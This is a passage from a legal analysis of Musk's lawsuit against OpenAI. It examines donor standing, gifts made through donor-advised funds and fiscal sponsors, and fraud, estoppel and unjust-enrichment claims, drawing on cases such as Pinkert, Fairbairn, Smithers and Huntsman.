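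This is a good answer to the internal affairs argument. A donor's claim about his own gift concerns property that an outsider transferred, and has little to do with how the board holds its meetings. *Horiike v. Humane Society of the United States*, which OpenAI cited, supports the judge on this point. The charity in that case was also a Delaware corporation, according to the caption, yet the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California used California's rules to decide whether a donor could sue.

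It does not answer OpenAI's argument about the definition, because a state may have the power to regulate a Delaware charity and still write a statute that covers only its own corporations. On the text alone, OpenAI probably had the better argument.

Winning that point would not necessarily have ended the case. If section 5142 does not cover Delaware corporations, its narrow list of who may sue does not protect them either, and Musk could still rely on common-law standing. If courts treated the list as complete, a settlor might, oddly, be able to sue a Delaware charity in California more easily than a California one. *L.B. Research* suggests they might not, because Vogel discussed donor standing at length without mentioning section 5142.

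Musk also invoked a state law on charitable fundraising, section 17510.8 of the Business and Professions Code, which requires a charity to use contributions for the purposes it declared when soliciting them. OpenAI replied that the law restates existing duties and gives donors no right to sue. It also argued that the law covers appeals to the public, not to an organization's own members. Musk had been a member, and OpenAI said it had not solicited him after he left the board. The judge found that Musk had standing without relying on this law.

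### Delaware, Connecticut and New York

Musk's position would probably have been worse under Delaware law. OpenAI relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which Delaware's highest court wrote that a founder's gift goes "outright to the corporation to be used for its corporate purposes". On that view, an ordinary gift creates no separate trust and therefore no settlor. But the Attorney General had brought *Oberly*, so the court did not have to decide whether a donor with a specific restriction could sue.

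Delaware does not appear to reserve enforcement entirely for the Attorney General. In *Holt*, Traynor cited decisions including Delaware's *Cannon v. Stephens* for the view that others may sometimes sue.

Connecticut has rejected donor standing more directly. The Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport matching grants for scholarships in medical fields, and the university used them for nursing students. The university closed its nursing school in 1991, and the foundation alleged that it had mixed the scholarship money with its general funds. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue because it had not expressly kept the right to do so. A state law on charitable funds let donors release restrictions but not enforce them.

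The purpose in *Herzog* was much clearer than any Musk could show. A donor can therefore prove a specific restriction, point to an apparent breach and still lose on standing alone. The court also worried that a right to sue might endanger donors' tax deductions. That concern seems stronger for a right to take the money back than for a right to make the charity spend it as agreed.

A New York appeal court reached the opposite result in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). In 1971, Brinkley Smithers promised the hospital $10 million for the treatment of alcoholism, and the hospital used some of the money to buy a Manhattan mansion for a rehabilitation center. After his death, the hospital announced it would move the center and sell the building. His widow, Adele, discovered that it had also transferred money from his gift to its general accounts.

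The hospital returned nearly $5 million in 1995 after the state's Attorney General demanded it, and the two reached a settlement in 1998. Adele Smithers thought the settlement was too lenient and sued on behalf of her husband's estate. The court let her suit proceed, reasoning that a donor is often better placed than the Attorney General to watch over a gift and that both could have standing. If California followed *Smithers*, Musk could sue despite the Attorneys General's 2025 agreements with OpenAI. But he would still have to prove the terms of his gifts, whereas Smithers's husband had negotiated his in detail with the hospital.

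These decisions do not show a settled national trend. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have enacted but California has not, also lets settlors enforce charitable trusts. Gonzalez Rogers was therefore right that the law has moved in settlors' favor, but much of that movement has come from legislatures in other states, so it is weaker evidence of what California's courts would do on their own.

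### Should donors have the right to sue?

Iris Goodwin (2005), in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts*, warned that letting donors sue would shift power to them from charities. As part of civil society, charities are supposed to judge public needs for themselves. A university that fears a lawsuit from its largest donor may keep an outdated program going, even if the donor would probably lose. Evelyn Brody (2007) was also skeptical of donor standing in *From the Dead Hand to the Living Dead*. Lawyers have long worried about the "dead hand" of donors who control property after death, and a right to sue can let living donors keep control as well.

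Musk's case illustrates these dangers. He founded a competing AI company in 2023, sued OpenAI the next year and then joined a bid to buy its assets. OpenAI described him as "a frustrated commercial competitor" trying to slow it down. Giving him standing also gives him access to a rival's internal documents and the chance to block its plans, whatever his reasons for suing.

But a bad motive does not make a claim false, and rivals sometimes have the money and knowledge to uncover a real breach. A court can also limit the donor's benefit by sending any recovery to charity. In a dispute involving school booster clubs, the California Court of Appeal (2014) distinguished suits to enforce a trust from suits by "any disgruntled donor" seeking personal damages. Denying donors personal damages removes the financial reward for suing, but a competitor could still gain from delay.

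The main argument for donor standing is that the state can do little on its own. Guerrero noted that California had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets, and the Attorney General told the court that he could not police them alone. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on private enforcement in California, argues that the office has too many other duties to make individual gifts a priority. In *L.B. Research*, the donor had already complained to the Attorney General, who objected to the appointment, but UCLA made it anyway.

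These figures support more enforcement, though not necessarily by donors. Directors know far more than donors about what a charity is doing, and after *Turner* a board cannot end a director's lawsuit by removing that director. But relying on directors may not work when the whole board supports the change, as can happen when an AI laboratory needs capital. A donor is then one of the few people outside the board with a reason to object.

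The fear of endless lawsuits is a weak argument against letting settlors sue, because most donors attach no terms and so create no trust. Goodwin's concern about control is harder to answer, because it applies most strongly to large gifts with detailed conditions, whose donors can most easily show that they are settlors.

Requiring donors to reserve the right to sue in writing, as Patton did, would be a sensible compromise for someone like Musk. The charity could refuse the gift or negotiate the terms, and later donors and investors could find out about them. The requirement would do little for a thousand people who each gave a laboratory $100 because it promised to publish its research. They would have no bargaining power and little reason to pay for a lawsuit, so they would still depend on the Attorney General.

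## Gifts made through donor-advised funds and fiscal sponsors

A donor who sues over a gift must first show that the gift was his. None of the roughly $38 million Musk gave went directly from him to OpenAI. The early gifts went through YC.org, a nonprofit linked to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. Later gifts went through charities founded by the investment companies Vanguard and Fidelity. OpenAI argued that these intermediaries were its donors and that Musk had no remaining rights to enforce.

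### One dollar by two routes

YC.org was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, a tax-exempt charity that receives donations for a project without its own exemption. OpenAI told Musk to donate through it. According to the January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, YC.org assured him before he paid that it would "be able to grant funds to OpenAI". This was not a promise to make the grants, since tax law requires a fiscal sponsor to keep control and discretion over the money. OpenAI also quoted a handbook on fiscal sponsorship under which no agreement may let the donor choose which project receives the money.

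Once OpenAI had its own exemption, Musk switched to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Section 4966 of the federal tax code defines a donor-advised fund by three features:

- The account is separate, and the charity identifies it by the contributions of a particular donor or donors.
- The charity that sponsors the account owns and controls it.
- The donor has, or reasonably expects to have, "advisory privileges" over how the charity invests or distributes the money.

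To take a deduction, the donor also needs a written acknowledgment that the charity has "exclusive legal control" of the contribution. The donor takes the deduction for the year of the contribution, even if the money stays in the account for a decade. Someone with an unusually high income one year can therefore take the deduction that year and choose the charities later.

| Where the dollar is | Who owns it | Who can direct it | Tax deduction |
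|---|---|---|---|
| With Musk | Musk | Musk | None yet |
| At YC.org | YC.org | YC.org, though Musk expects it to pay OpenAI | Arises when Musk pays YC.org |
| At Vanguard or Fidelity | The sponsoring charity | The sponsoring charity, after hearing Musk's advice | Arises when Musk pays into the account |
| At OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, within its charitable purposes and any valid restriction | No second deduction |

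In practice, Musk got what he asked for. Neither side identified an occasion when an intermediary failed to pass his money to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's two arguments

OpenAI mainly argued that Musk had given up every legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it. By that reasoning, if a woman gives her brother $100 and he gives it to a museum, she cannot sue the museum over how it spends the money. OpenAI cited a 2014 ruling from a federal court in Virginia that donors gave up their claims to a donor-advised fund's assets when they accepted the tax advantages. It added that no court had ever let such a donor bring a breach-of-trust claim against the charity that ultimately received the money.

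OpenAI also argued that even if the gifts had created a trust, Musk was not its settlor. The transfers came from Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, so on this view those organizations held any rights that California gives a settlor.

The main argument rested partly on Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes between parties with something at stake. A plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury, that the defendant probably caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. A charity's employee who is owed wages has such an injury, but a newspaper reader who disapproves of the charity's spending does not.

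Article III's standing requirement does not bind state courts, so a donor could have standing under California law and still be unable to sue in federal court. Musk sued in federal court, so he needed standing under both Article III and California law.

### *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*

Philip Pinkert opened a donor-advised fund at Schwab Charitable in 2007. He later sued on behalf of all the account holders, accusing the charity of choosing expensive investments when cheaper versions existed and of overpaying its affiliate, the brokerage Charles Schwab & Co., for services. He said both practices left less in his account to give away. He did not claim that Schwab had hidden its fees or charged more than he had agreed to pay.

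Tax Notes' *Donor Lacks Standing to Sue Over Management of Donor-Advised Fund* (2021) reproduces Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's ruling dismissing Pinkert's case. She reasoned that Pinkert had exchanged title and control for an immediate tax deduction, so the fees did not come out of anything he owned. He compared his advisory rights to carbon-trading credits, which a court had treated as valuable property, but Beeler found the comparison unconvincing because the owner of a credit can sell it. She separately held that he also lacked standing under California law.

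In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), the Ninth Circuit affirmed on narrower grounds. Pinkert had argued that a smaller account would damage his reputation for generosity, limit how strongly he could express his values, and force him to contribute more. The court found that he had not alleged that any of this had happened or was about to happen. It also found that he had no property right to direct the money, because Schwab's policies made contributions "irrevocable and unconditional" and gave Schwab the final decision on every grant. He had a right to offer advice, but Schwab had never refused to listen to it. The court did not consider California law.

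Judge Daniel Bress would have gone further. He wrote separately that a donor who has irrevocably given money away cannot sue in federal court over harm that the charity's spending does to his reputation or self-expression. He gave the traditional reason, that misuse of the money injures the community and not the donor.

Bress's reasoning would also count against many direct donors, because they too have given up their money. He mentioned a "mega donor" whose gift wins him a seat on a charity's board, a position close to Musk's. But the other two judges did not join that part of his opinion. Bress also noted that nobody had accused Schwab of obtaining Pinkert's money through false statements, so his view does not rule out a claim by a donor who alleges fraud.

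### How the January 2026 ruling distinguished *Pinkert*

Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk did not lose his standing by using intermediaries. She thought OpenAI had read *Pinkert* too broadly, because Pinkert was suing his own fund over its fees, while Musk was suing the final recipient for breaking the terms of his gift. That difference does not clearly favor Musk, since Pinkert at least had a written agreement with the organization he sued.

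She also relied on Musk's right to advise the funds, which he had used to send money to OpenAI. This seems to hurt his case, because the appeal judges in *Pinkert* asked whether anyone had infringed the donor's advisory right. Nobody infringed Musk's, since Vanguard and Fidelity did what he recommended.

Her last distinction was that Beeler had already dealt with "this precise scenario". Beeler had distinguished *L.B. Research*, the case about the UCLA professorship, because the donor there "gave a restricted gift and sued to enforce the restriction". But Beeler wrote this in the part of her ruling on California law, which the Ninth Circuit did not review, so it has little bearing on Article III. The scenario also differed, because the UCLA donor had not given through a donor-advised fund.

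Musk had a better argument available. If California law gives a settlor the right to have a charity follow his terms, a breach of those terms could injure him personally. People can have a legal right to performance without owning the property, as when a customer sues a builder for breach of contract. The main difficulty is Bress's historical point. Federal courts look for injuries like those that courts have traditionally recognized, and courts traditionally turned donors away.

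If Musk appeals, the Ninth Circuit will have to decide whether he had standing under Article III before it considers the filing deadline, even if neither side raises the issue. A ruling that he lacked standing would end the trust claim in federal court without deciding whether a trust existed. He could try again in state court, but the filing deadline would probably bar the claim there too.

### Did any fund pass on a restriction?

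An argument based on Musk's terms works only if those terms applied to the money OpenAI received. Fidelity, for example, could have sent a letter with its check limiting the grant to open-source research. OpenAI told the court there was no evidence that Fidelity, Vanguard or YC.org had attached any such restriction, and that Musk had no power to make them do so.

Gonzalez Rogers cited nothing to contradict this. She stressed that the funds had followed Musk's advice to give money to OpenAI, but the record she described does not show that he ever advised them to restrict the gifts to a particular purpose, such as open-source research.

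Musk could answer that he had told OpenAI his terms directly, and that everyone knew the money came from him. Suppose a donor emails a laboratory, "Fidelity will send you $5 million, which you may use only for research you publish," and the laboratory accepts the check without objecting. It would be unfair to let the laboratory ignore the email because the check came from Fidelity. But people normally create trusts over property they own, and the $5 million already belonged to Fidelity. The email would better support a claim that the laboratory had made a promise or misled the donor.

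If one person supplies the money for a trust and has someone else set it up, a court may look past the formal transfer and treat the supplier as the settlor. Musk would fit that description if the donor-advised funds had only passed his money along. But a fund that does only what its donor says may not have the "exclusive legal control" on which the donor's tax deduction depends. Musk would therefore cast doubt on his own tax position by emphasizing his control over the grants.

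The judge wrote that OpenAI had "conceded" that Musk's contributions to the funds were unconditional and irrevocable, but this was the premise of OpenAI's own argument. She did not directly answer the claim that the intermediaries were the settlors. In a footnote, she identified Musk as the settlor because a settlor is the person who creates the trust, but the parties disputed who had created it.

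OpenAI's position is least attractive for the money that went through YC.org. OpenAI chose that route, and a charity should not be able to cancel a donor's terms by telling him where to send the check. *Pinkert* also did not involve a fiscal sponsor. Musk's argument is weaker for the later gifts, because OpenAI had its tax exemption by then and he could have given to it directly and still taken a deduction.

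### When the fund itself makes a promise

Malcolm and Emily Fairbairn, two hedge fund managers facing a large tax bill, gave Fidelity Charitable 1.93 million shares in Energous, a wireless-charging company, in the last days of 2017. Fidelity Charitable sold them all in the final two and a half hours of the year's trading. The couple sued, saying its representative had promised to use sophisticated trading methods, sell no more than 10% of the daily trading volume, let them advise on a minimum price, and wait until January to sell.

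In November 2018, Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California let *Fairbairn v. Fidelity Investments Charitable Gift Fund* continue. The Fairbairns alleged that Fidelity had given them unusually strong rights, including that no grant could leave the account unless they acted. Corley had to assume this was true at that stage, and she held that it gave them standing to sue for negligence.

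Fidelity then argued that the couple could not both claim a tax deduction and enforce promises about the shares. Corley's answer, in Tax Notes' *Couple Granted Summary Judgment in Donation Mishandling Suit* (2020), was that Fidelity's authorities did not show that a fund loses exclusive legal control by making a promise before it receives a gift. Some of them instead concerned donors who could impose conditions afterwards. If the promises did disqualify the deduction, the Internal Revenue Service could pursue the Fairbairns for the tax, but Fidelity would still have to keep its promises.

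Her reasoning weakens OpenAI's suggestion that a donor who takes the deduction gives up every claim connected with the money. But the Fairbairns sued the organization that had made the promises and received their shares, whereas Musk did not accuse Vanguard or Fidelity of breaking a promise. *Fairbairn* therefore better supports his claim that OpenAI's founders deceived him than his claim that OpenAI received the money in trust.

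The Fairbairns lost at trial in *Fairbairn v. Fidelity Investments Charitable Gift Fund* (N.D. Cal. 2021). Judge Corley found that they had proved only Fidelity's promise to limit its sales to 10% of daily trading volume, and that Fidelity had kept it by selling about 6.7% of the day's volume. Emily Fairbairn had confirmed a 20% fee discount by email, but neither she nor her husband had written down the alleged promises about price and timing. Corley also found that the couple could not reasonably have relied on those promises, partly because their tax bill meant they had to give the shares away regardless. Musk, also a wealthy donor, faced a similar problem because he had left his most important terms out of the paperwork.

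### How much giving depends on the answer

Gonzalez Rogers warned that OpenAI's rule would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". Donor-advised funds handle a great deal of money. National Philanthropic Trust, one of the largest sponsors, has $66 billion in assets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and granted $6.61 billion to more than 48,000 charities in the year to June 2025 (The NonProfit Times, *National Philanthropic Trust Grants Grew 20% To $6.6B*). Donors at DAFgiving360, formerly Schwab Charitable, granted nearly $10 billion in 2025 (Pulse 2.0, *DAFgiving360 Donors Grant Nearly $10 Billion to Charities*).

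Those two sponsors alone therefore pay out more than $16 billion a year, over 400 times what Musk gave OpenAI. BriefGlance's *Vanguard Charitable Hits $3.9B Record Amid Donor-Advised Fund Boom* cites research showing that total assets in donor-advised funds rose 27.5% in fiscal 2024.

These figures overstate the problem, because they include general-purpose grants, which a donor could not enforce by either route. Under OpenAI's rule, the fund would be the only possible settlor of a restricted grant. But a sponsor that pays tens of thousands of charities has little reason to sue one of them over a condition that mattered mainly to the donor.

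A donor who wants to restrict a gift made through a donor-advised fund should ask the sponsor to put the restriction in its grant letter. The donor should also get the charity to agree in writing that the donor may enforce it.

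## What a donor's reliance on the founders' statements can support

Musk did not need a charitable trust to complain that someone had lied to him, but a donor who makes that complaint must usually prove that he believed what he heard and acted on it. Donors without a contract have four main claims of this kind:

| Claim | What the donor must prove | Is reliance required? |
|---|---|---|
| Promissory fraud | The speaker made a promise he did not intend to keep, in order to get the donor to act. The donor reasonably relied on it and suffered harm. | Yes |
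| Constructive fraud | The defendant had a fiduciary or confidential relationship with the donor and breached it by an act, omission or concealment. The donor relied on this and suffered harm. | Yes |
| Promissory estoppel | The defendant made a clear promise. The donor reasonably and foreseeably relied on it and suffered harm. | Yes |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the donor's expense. | Only if the alleged injustice is a fraud |

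Suppose a laboratory's director tells a donor, "We will never take investors," and the donor sends $1 million. If the director already planned to sign a deal with investors, he has committed promissory fraud. If he meant what he said and changed his mind a year later, he has not committed promissory fraud, but the donor could try promissory estoppel, which makes a promise enforceable because someone reasonably acted on it. If the director owed the donor a fiduciary duty, which would require him to put the donor's interests first as a trustee must, and hid negotiations with investors, the donor could allege constructive fraud without proving an intent to deceive. For unjust enrichment, the donor would have to show why it is unfair for the laboratory to keep the money.

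Musk pleaded promissory estoppel in his 2024 state lawsuit but not in the federal case. The other three claims were before Gonzalez Rogers when she ruled in January 2026.

### What the founders told Musk, and what Brockman wrote down

The fraud claim began with an email Musk sent on September 20, 2017, refusing to give any more money without a firm commitment to the nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup".

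Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman answered through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and also had a role at OpenAI. He told her he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", and Altman told her he was "great with keeping non-profit". In November, Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk plans for raising more charitable money. As late as January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

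Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained before trial and call a diary, give a different impression. In September 2017 he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wondered what would take him to $1 billion. On November 6, after talking with Sutskever, he recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

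### A false promise or vague enthusiasm?

The California Supreme Court explained in *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996) that making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a person who promises without that intention misrepresents a fact about his own mind. The plaintiff in that case said an employer had persuaded him to leave his job in New York by promising job security it did not mean to provide. A broken promise is not fraud in itself, because people honestly change their plans.

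On Musk's reading, the founders did the same to him. He had offered them a choice between a nonprofit and a startup, and they chose the nonprofit. They had spent the preceding weeks discussing a for-profit affiliate, so he could reasonably take their choice as ruling one out. If they still wanted one, their assurances were false when they gave them.

OpenAI called the assurances "at best, expressions of present feeling". It cited a 1996 ruling in which a federal judge found that even a statement that someone was "committed" to a company was too vague to support a fraud claim. It also denied that the nonprofit had ever become a for-profit. OpenAI, Inc. remained a nonprofit after 2019, although its staff and technology moved to a subsidiary. Altman could therefore have been enthusiastic about the nonprofit and still thought it needed a subsidiary.

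The argument about feelings is only partly convincing. Lord Justice Bowen, an English judge, said in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. If Altman was not enthusiastic, saying that he was could be a lie. The larger problem is that enthusiasm for one structure does not rule out plans for another. Musk had asked for a firm commitment, and "enthusiastic" is noticeably weaker than that.

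Gonzalez Rogers had already considered the vagueness argument at the pleading stage in May 2025. She called it a toss-up whether Musk had identified "legally binding promises" but let the claim continue. She described the statements as "actionable non-puffery", according to Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025). Puffery is vague praise that no sensible person would rely on, such as a restaurant's claim to serve the best coffee in town.

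By January 2026 she also had the notes, and she wrote in the ruling on FindLaw that a jury could read them as showing that Brockman intended to deceive Musk about the nonprofit structure. She wrote that Brockman could not claim to be committed because that would be "a lie", which is slightly harsher than his conditional wording: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He may have been reminding himself not to make a promise he might break. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) also notes that some readings of the entries are innocuous.

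The founders were also arguing about who would control OpenAI. *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes emails showing that Musk wanted to be chief executive and that two co-founders thought this would give him too much power. Brockman's wish to "get out from Elon" may therefore have been more about Musk's terms than about the nonprofit. But the dispute over control does not explain away Brockman's prediction that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

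The dates of the notes are a bigger problem for Musk. Fraud depends on what the speaker intended when he spoke, and Brockman wrote the most damaging notes more than six weeks after the September assurances. They are better evidence of what he intended in January 2018, since he had already written by then that he wanted the b-corp. But by January he was promising only that OpenAI would try its best, which is harder to prove false. The notes also record Brockman's thoughts, and the ruling cites nothing comparable from Altman.

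The judge decided only that there was enough here for a jury to consider. The case against Brockman looks stronger than the case against Altman, although Altman's reply to Musk was the more prominent assurance.

### Which gifts could the assurances have caused?

Only money that Musk gave after an assurance can have been given because of it. Spreading the roughly $2.8 million in rent that he paid before leaving the board evenly over those months gives this estimate:

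| Gifts | Approximate amount | Before or after the assurances of September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly gifts, 2016 to August 2017 | $25.3 million | Before |
| Rent, September 2016 to September 2017 | $2 million | Before |
| Rent, late September 2017 to February 2018 | $0.8 million | After |
| Rent, February 2018 to September 2020 | Just under $10 million | After |

About $27 million of the $38 million, or 72%, therefore came too early. To recover that money through a fraud claim, Musk would have had to show that the founders were already lying in 2015 or 2016. He alleged false statements made before his gifts, but the ruling's evidence of dishonest intent starts in September 2017. Gonzalez Rogers treated the timing as a question about damages or the filing deadline, so it did not defeat the claim.

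Even within the later $10.7 million, some payments are weaker evidence of reliance than others. On February 11, 2018, Zilis wrote to Musk that OpenAI's leaders were "still not sure whether they'll stay a non-profit", according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. She listed the other options as raising money by selling equity or through a private sale of digital tokens. Musk left the board nine days later and went on paying the rent. It is hard to argue that he made those payments because of an assurance from the previous September, since his own employee had by then told him the matter was open.

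Musk received further warnings. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and OpenAI announced the subsidiary in March 2019. If Musk paid the rent evenly, nearly $6 million of it came after that announcement. To claim he was deceived into making those payments, he would need to have relied on a different false statement. The best candidate is Altman's message of March 2019, which said investors were clear that they "should never expect a profit". That was a misleading way to describe a company whose profit cap was above $250 billion, although a high cap is compatible with a warning that investors might lose everything.

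A donor can also rely on a statement by choosing not to act. In September 2017 Musk was still a voting director, and he could have opposed a for-profit plan from the board or tried to take the researchers elsewhere. If the assurances persuaded him to leave quietly, he lost those opportunities as well as the rent. But it would be difficult to value that loss in money, or to show that he left because he felt reassured. He had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, so he might not have used his vote to protect the nonprofit.

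### Did Musk believe them?

Musk's testimony was OpenAI's best evidence on reliance. He said that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled", and that the others' "real goal was to create a closed-source maximum-profit entity". OpenAI argued that he could not have relied on assurances he did not believe.

The judge disagreed because suspecting something is different from knowing it. Musk voiced his doubts, the founders tried to calm them, and he kept giving some money for three more years. He testified that he agreed to continue once he understood that the "fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued". The judge's reasoning is fair, though limited. People often ask for reassurance because they are suspicious, and it would be odd to excuse a liar because his victim needed persuading.

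Musk's later giving suggests that the reassurance had only a limited effect. He had said he would resume funding after a firm commitment, yet the $5 million quarterly gifts never resumed. His giving fell from a rate of $20 million a year to less than $4 million. If Altman's email had satisfied him, he would probably have gone back to the old amount. Continuing to pay an office lease is weaker evidence of trust than resuming those gifts would have been.

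Reliance must also be reasonable. Musk was a co-founder with lawyers, a board seat and his own employee in the discussions, so he could have checked what the founders told him more easily than almost any other donor. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says that in early 2017 he had OpenAI researchers work on Tesla's self-driving system, then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI concludes that he "never truly treated OpenAI as an independent non-profit". A jury might have doubted how much the nonprofit structure mattered to him, though this conduct does not prove that he disbelieved the founders in September.

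### Other donors who said a charity deceived them

Gonzalez Rogers took part of her definition of fraud from a case that James Huntsman brought against the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Huntsman, a former member, had given the church millions of dollars in tithes. Its leaders had said that no tithing money would go toward City Creek Center, a commercial development in Salt Lake City. The church then spent about $1.4 billion on the project, using earnings from invested reserves that included past tithes. Huntsman argued that those earnings were tithing money too.

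An eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled against him in January 2025. The majority found that no reasonable jury could call the church's statements false, because the church had said publicly that the money would come from the "earnings of invested reserve funds". Some of the judges would also have held that the First Amendment barred the case.

Huntsman relied on a more specific statement than Musk did, and he still lost because the court read it together with the church's explanation. OpenAI could similarly argue that it kept its nonprofit, as its founders had said it would. But the church disclosed its source of funds when it made the promise, while the founders did not tell Musk in September 2017 that a for-profit subsidiary was compatible with the "non-profit structure". Huntsman also had no private notes in which a church leader worried about having been dishonest.

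David Dell'Aquila, a donor to the National Rifle Association, sued it in Tennessee in 2019. He alleged that it had asked for money to defend gun rights and teach gun safety while spending heavily on personal luxuries for its chief executive, Wayne LaPierre. In *Dell'Aquila v. National Rifle Association*, a federal judge in 2020 refused the first request to dismiss the fraud claim against the association, but considered only whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether they were true.

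Dell'Aquila's theory is simpler than Musk's. If a charity says donations support its programs while it is spending them on luxury travel, the donor can compare that statement with the accounts for the same period. A donor who complains about a change of structure two years later has to prove what someone was secretly planning. Fraud claims therefore fit concealed spending better than a mission that changes over time.

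### Constructive fraud and California's solicitation law

Constructive fraud does not require an intent to deceive, so it would help a donor who has no evidence of one, such as a founder's diary. Musk could have based such a claim on what OpenAI left out in 2019, including the size of the profit cap and the transfer of nearly all its technology. But he also needed a fiduciary relationship with OpenAI, and a charity does not normally have one with each donor.

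He tried to base that relationship on section 17510.8, the California fundraising law he had also cited to establish standing. It provides that a fiduciary relationship exists between a charity and "the person from whom a charitable contribution is being solicited", and that accepting a contribution "establishes a charitable trust". If a donor could sue under this section, any broken promise in a fundraising appeal could lead to a lawsuit.

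The section does not specify who can sue, and it states that it is "declarative of existing trust law principles". OpenAI argued that donors cannot use it, citing *Executive Committee v. Kaplan* (2004) and *Horiike v. Humane Society* (2016), in which federal trial judges in California held that only the Attorney General or a relator could enforce its duties. The judge in *Horiike* also dismissed related claims, including one for breach of fiduciary duty, because they were in effect attempts to enforce a charitable trust.

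This is probably right for a donor who wants a court to redirect the charity's money, but less clearly right for one who wants compensation because a charity concealed something from him before he gave. The legislature named the person solicited as the other party to the relationship, and the duty would mean little to him if he could never sue over a breach. Neither side cited a California appellate decision that settles the point.

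OpenAI objected that the law exempts appeals to a charity's own members. Musk had a possible answer, because section 17510.8 applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this article", and the membership exception is in the same article. This argument would let him count the fundraising plans of November 2017 as a solicitation. It would not help with the later rent if, as OpenAI said, it never asked him for that money.

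Gonzalez Rogers did not address any of this. She held that the constructive fraud claim depended on the alleged charitable trust, so it would go to trial with the trust claim. On that approach, a donor who cannot prove a trust cannot prove constructive fraud either, so the fraud claim adds little to the trust claim.

### Promissory estoppel, and why donors' pledges are easier to enforce

Promissory estoppel does not depend on what the speaker secretly intended, but it does require a clear promise, which is a difficulty for Musk. A judge who thought Altman's "enthusiastic" reply too vague for an express contract would probably think it too vague for estoppel as well. This may be why Musk left the claim out of his federal case, where he had better evidence of dishonesty than of definite terms.

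The usual statement of the doctrine is section 90 of the Second Restatement of Contracts. A promise is binding if the speaker should expect it to lead someone to act, it does so, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. Under a special rule in the section, charitable subscriptions, which are promises to give, are binding "without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance". A charity can therefore enforce a donor's pledge without showing that it relied on the pledge, but a donor who wants to enforce a charity's promise must still show reliance.

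Iowa's Supreme Court adopted that rule in *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone* (1974), making a telephone company pay the $15,000 it had promised to a new college. Many courts have not gone as far. In 1989, a Massachusetts court refused to enforce a dying man's oral promise of $25,000 to his synagogue against his estate, partly because the synagogue had not relied on it. But courts that require reliance or an exchange have often found one or the other on slight evidence.

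Musk himself made a promise of this kind in a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published. He urged the others to announce $1 billion in funding and said he would cover whatever other donors did not provide. Donors gave about $133 million through 2020. Under the Restatement's rule, OpenAI could have argued that Musk owed some of the difference, without proving that it had hired anyone because of his email. Musk could have disputed that an informal email was a pledge, and California has not clearly adopted the rule. Still, his statement about money was more definite than anything Altman wrote about the nonprofit in September 2017.

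The difference has practical reasons. A pledge usually names a sum, so a judge knows what to order, and a charity may rely on it to plan a building. A charity's description of its mission is open-ended, and thousands of donors may have understood it differently. These reasons justify caution about vague statements, but they do not explain why a donor who has already acted by paying should be worse off than a charity that has not yet spent anything.

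One famous pledge case suggests a way to treat donor and charity more evenly. Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000 for a scholarship fund in her name, paid $1,000 and later changed her mind. In 1927, New York's highest court held her estate liable for the rest. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that when the college accepted the first payment, it took on a duty to maintain the memorial as she had wished. On that reasoning, the donor was bound because the charity was bound too. But Johnston had put her condition in writing with the pledge, and Musk had no such document.

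### Unjust enrichment covered all the gifts

Unjust enrichment had a large advantage for Musk because it did not require him to connect each payment to a particular assurance. The claim could therefore cover the $27 million he gave before September 2017. He argued that OpenAI had taken the money under an understanding about its mission and had then failed to honor that understanding.

Apart from the filing deadline, OpenAI made two main objections. One was that under California law a plaintiff who sues for a wrong such as fraud cannot also seek repayment for the same conduct. The judge answered that the claims rested on different facts, because one concerned an agreement and the other false statements. That distinction is weak, because Musk's complaint, in a passage OpenAI quoted, based unjust enrichment partly on money solicited "under the false pretense" that it was for charity. His lawyers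 had to confirm at the hearing that he was no longer relying on fraud for this claim.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had never expected to be paid back. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that the claimant must have expected payment only when the claim is for services, and Musk was suing over money. That distinguishes his claim from the cases about unpaid work, but OpenAI had a closer precedent in *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship* (2023). Coleman said he had donated his services to a university on condition that it keep its campus permanently. The California Court of Appeal rejected his claim, partly because he was really trying to enforce the terms of a conditional donation, and that reason applies equally to money. The decision is unpublished, so it binds no other court, and Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss it.

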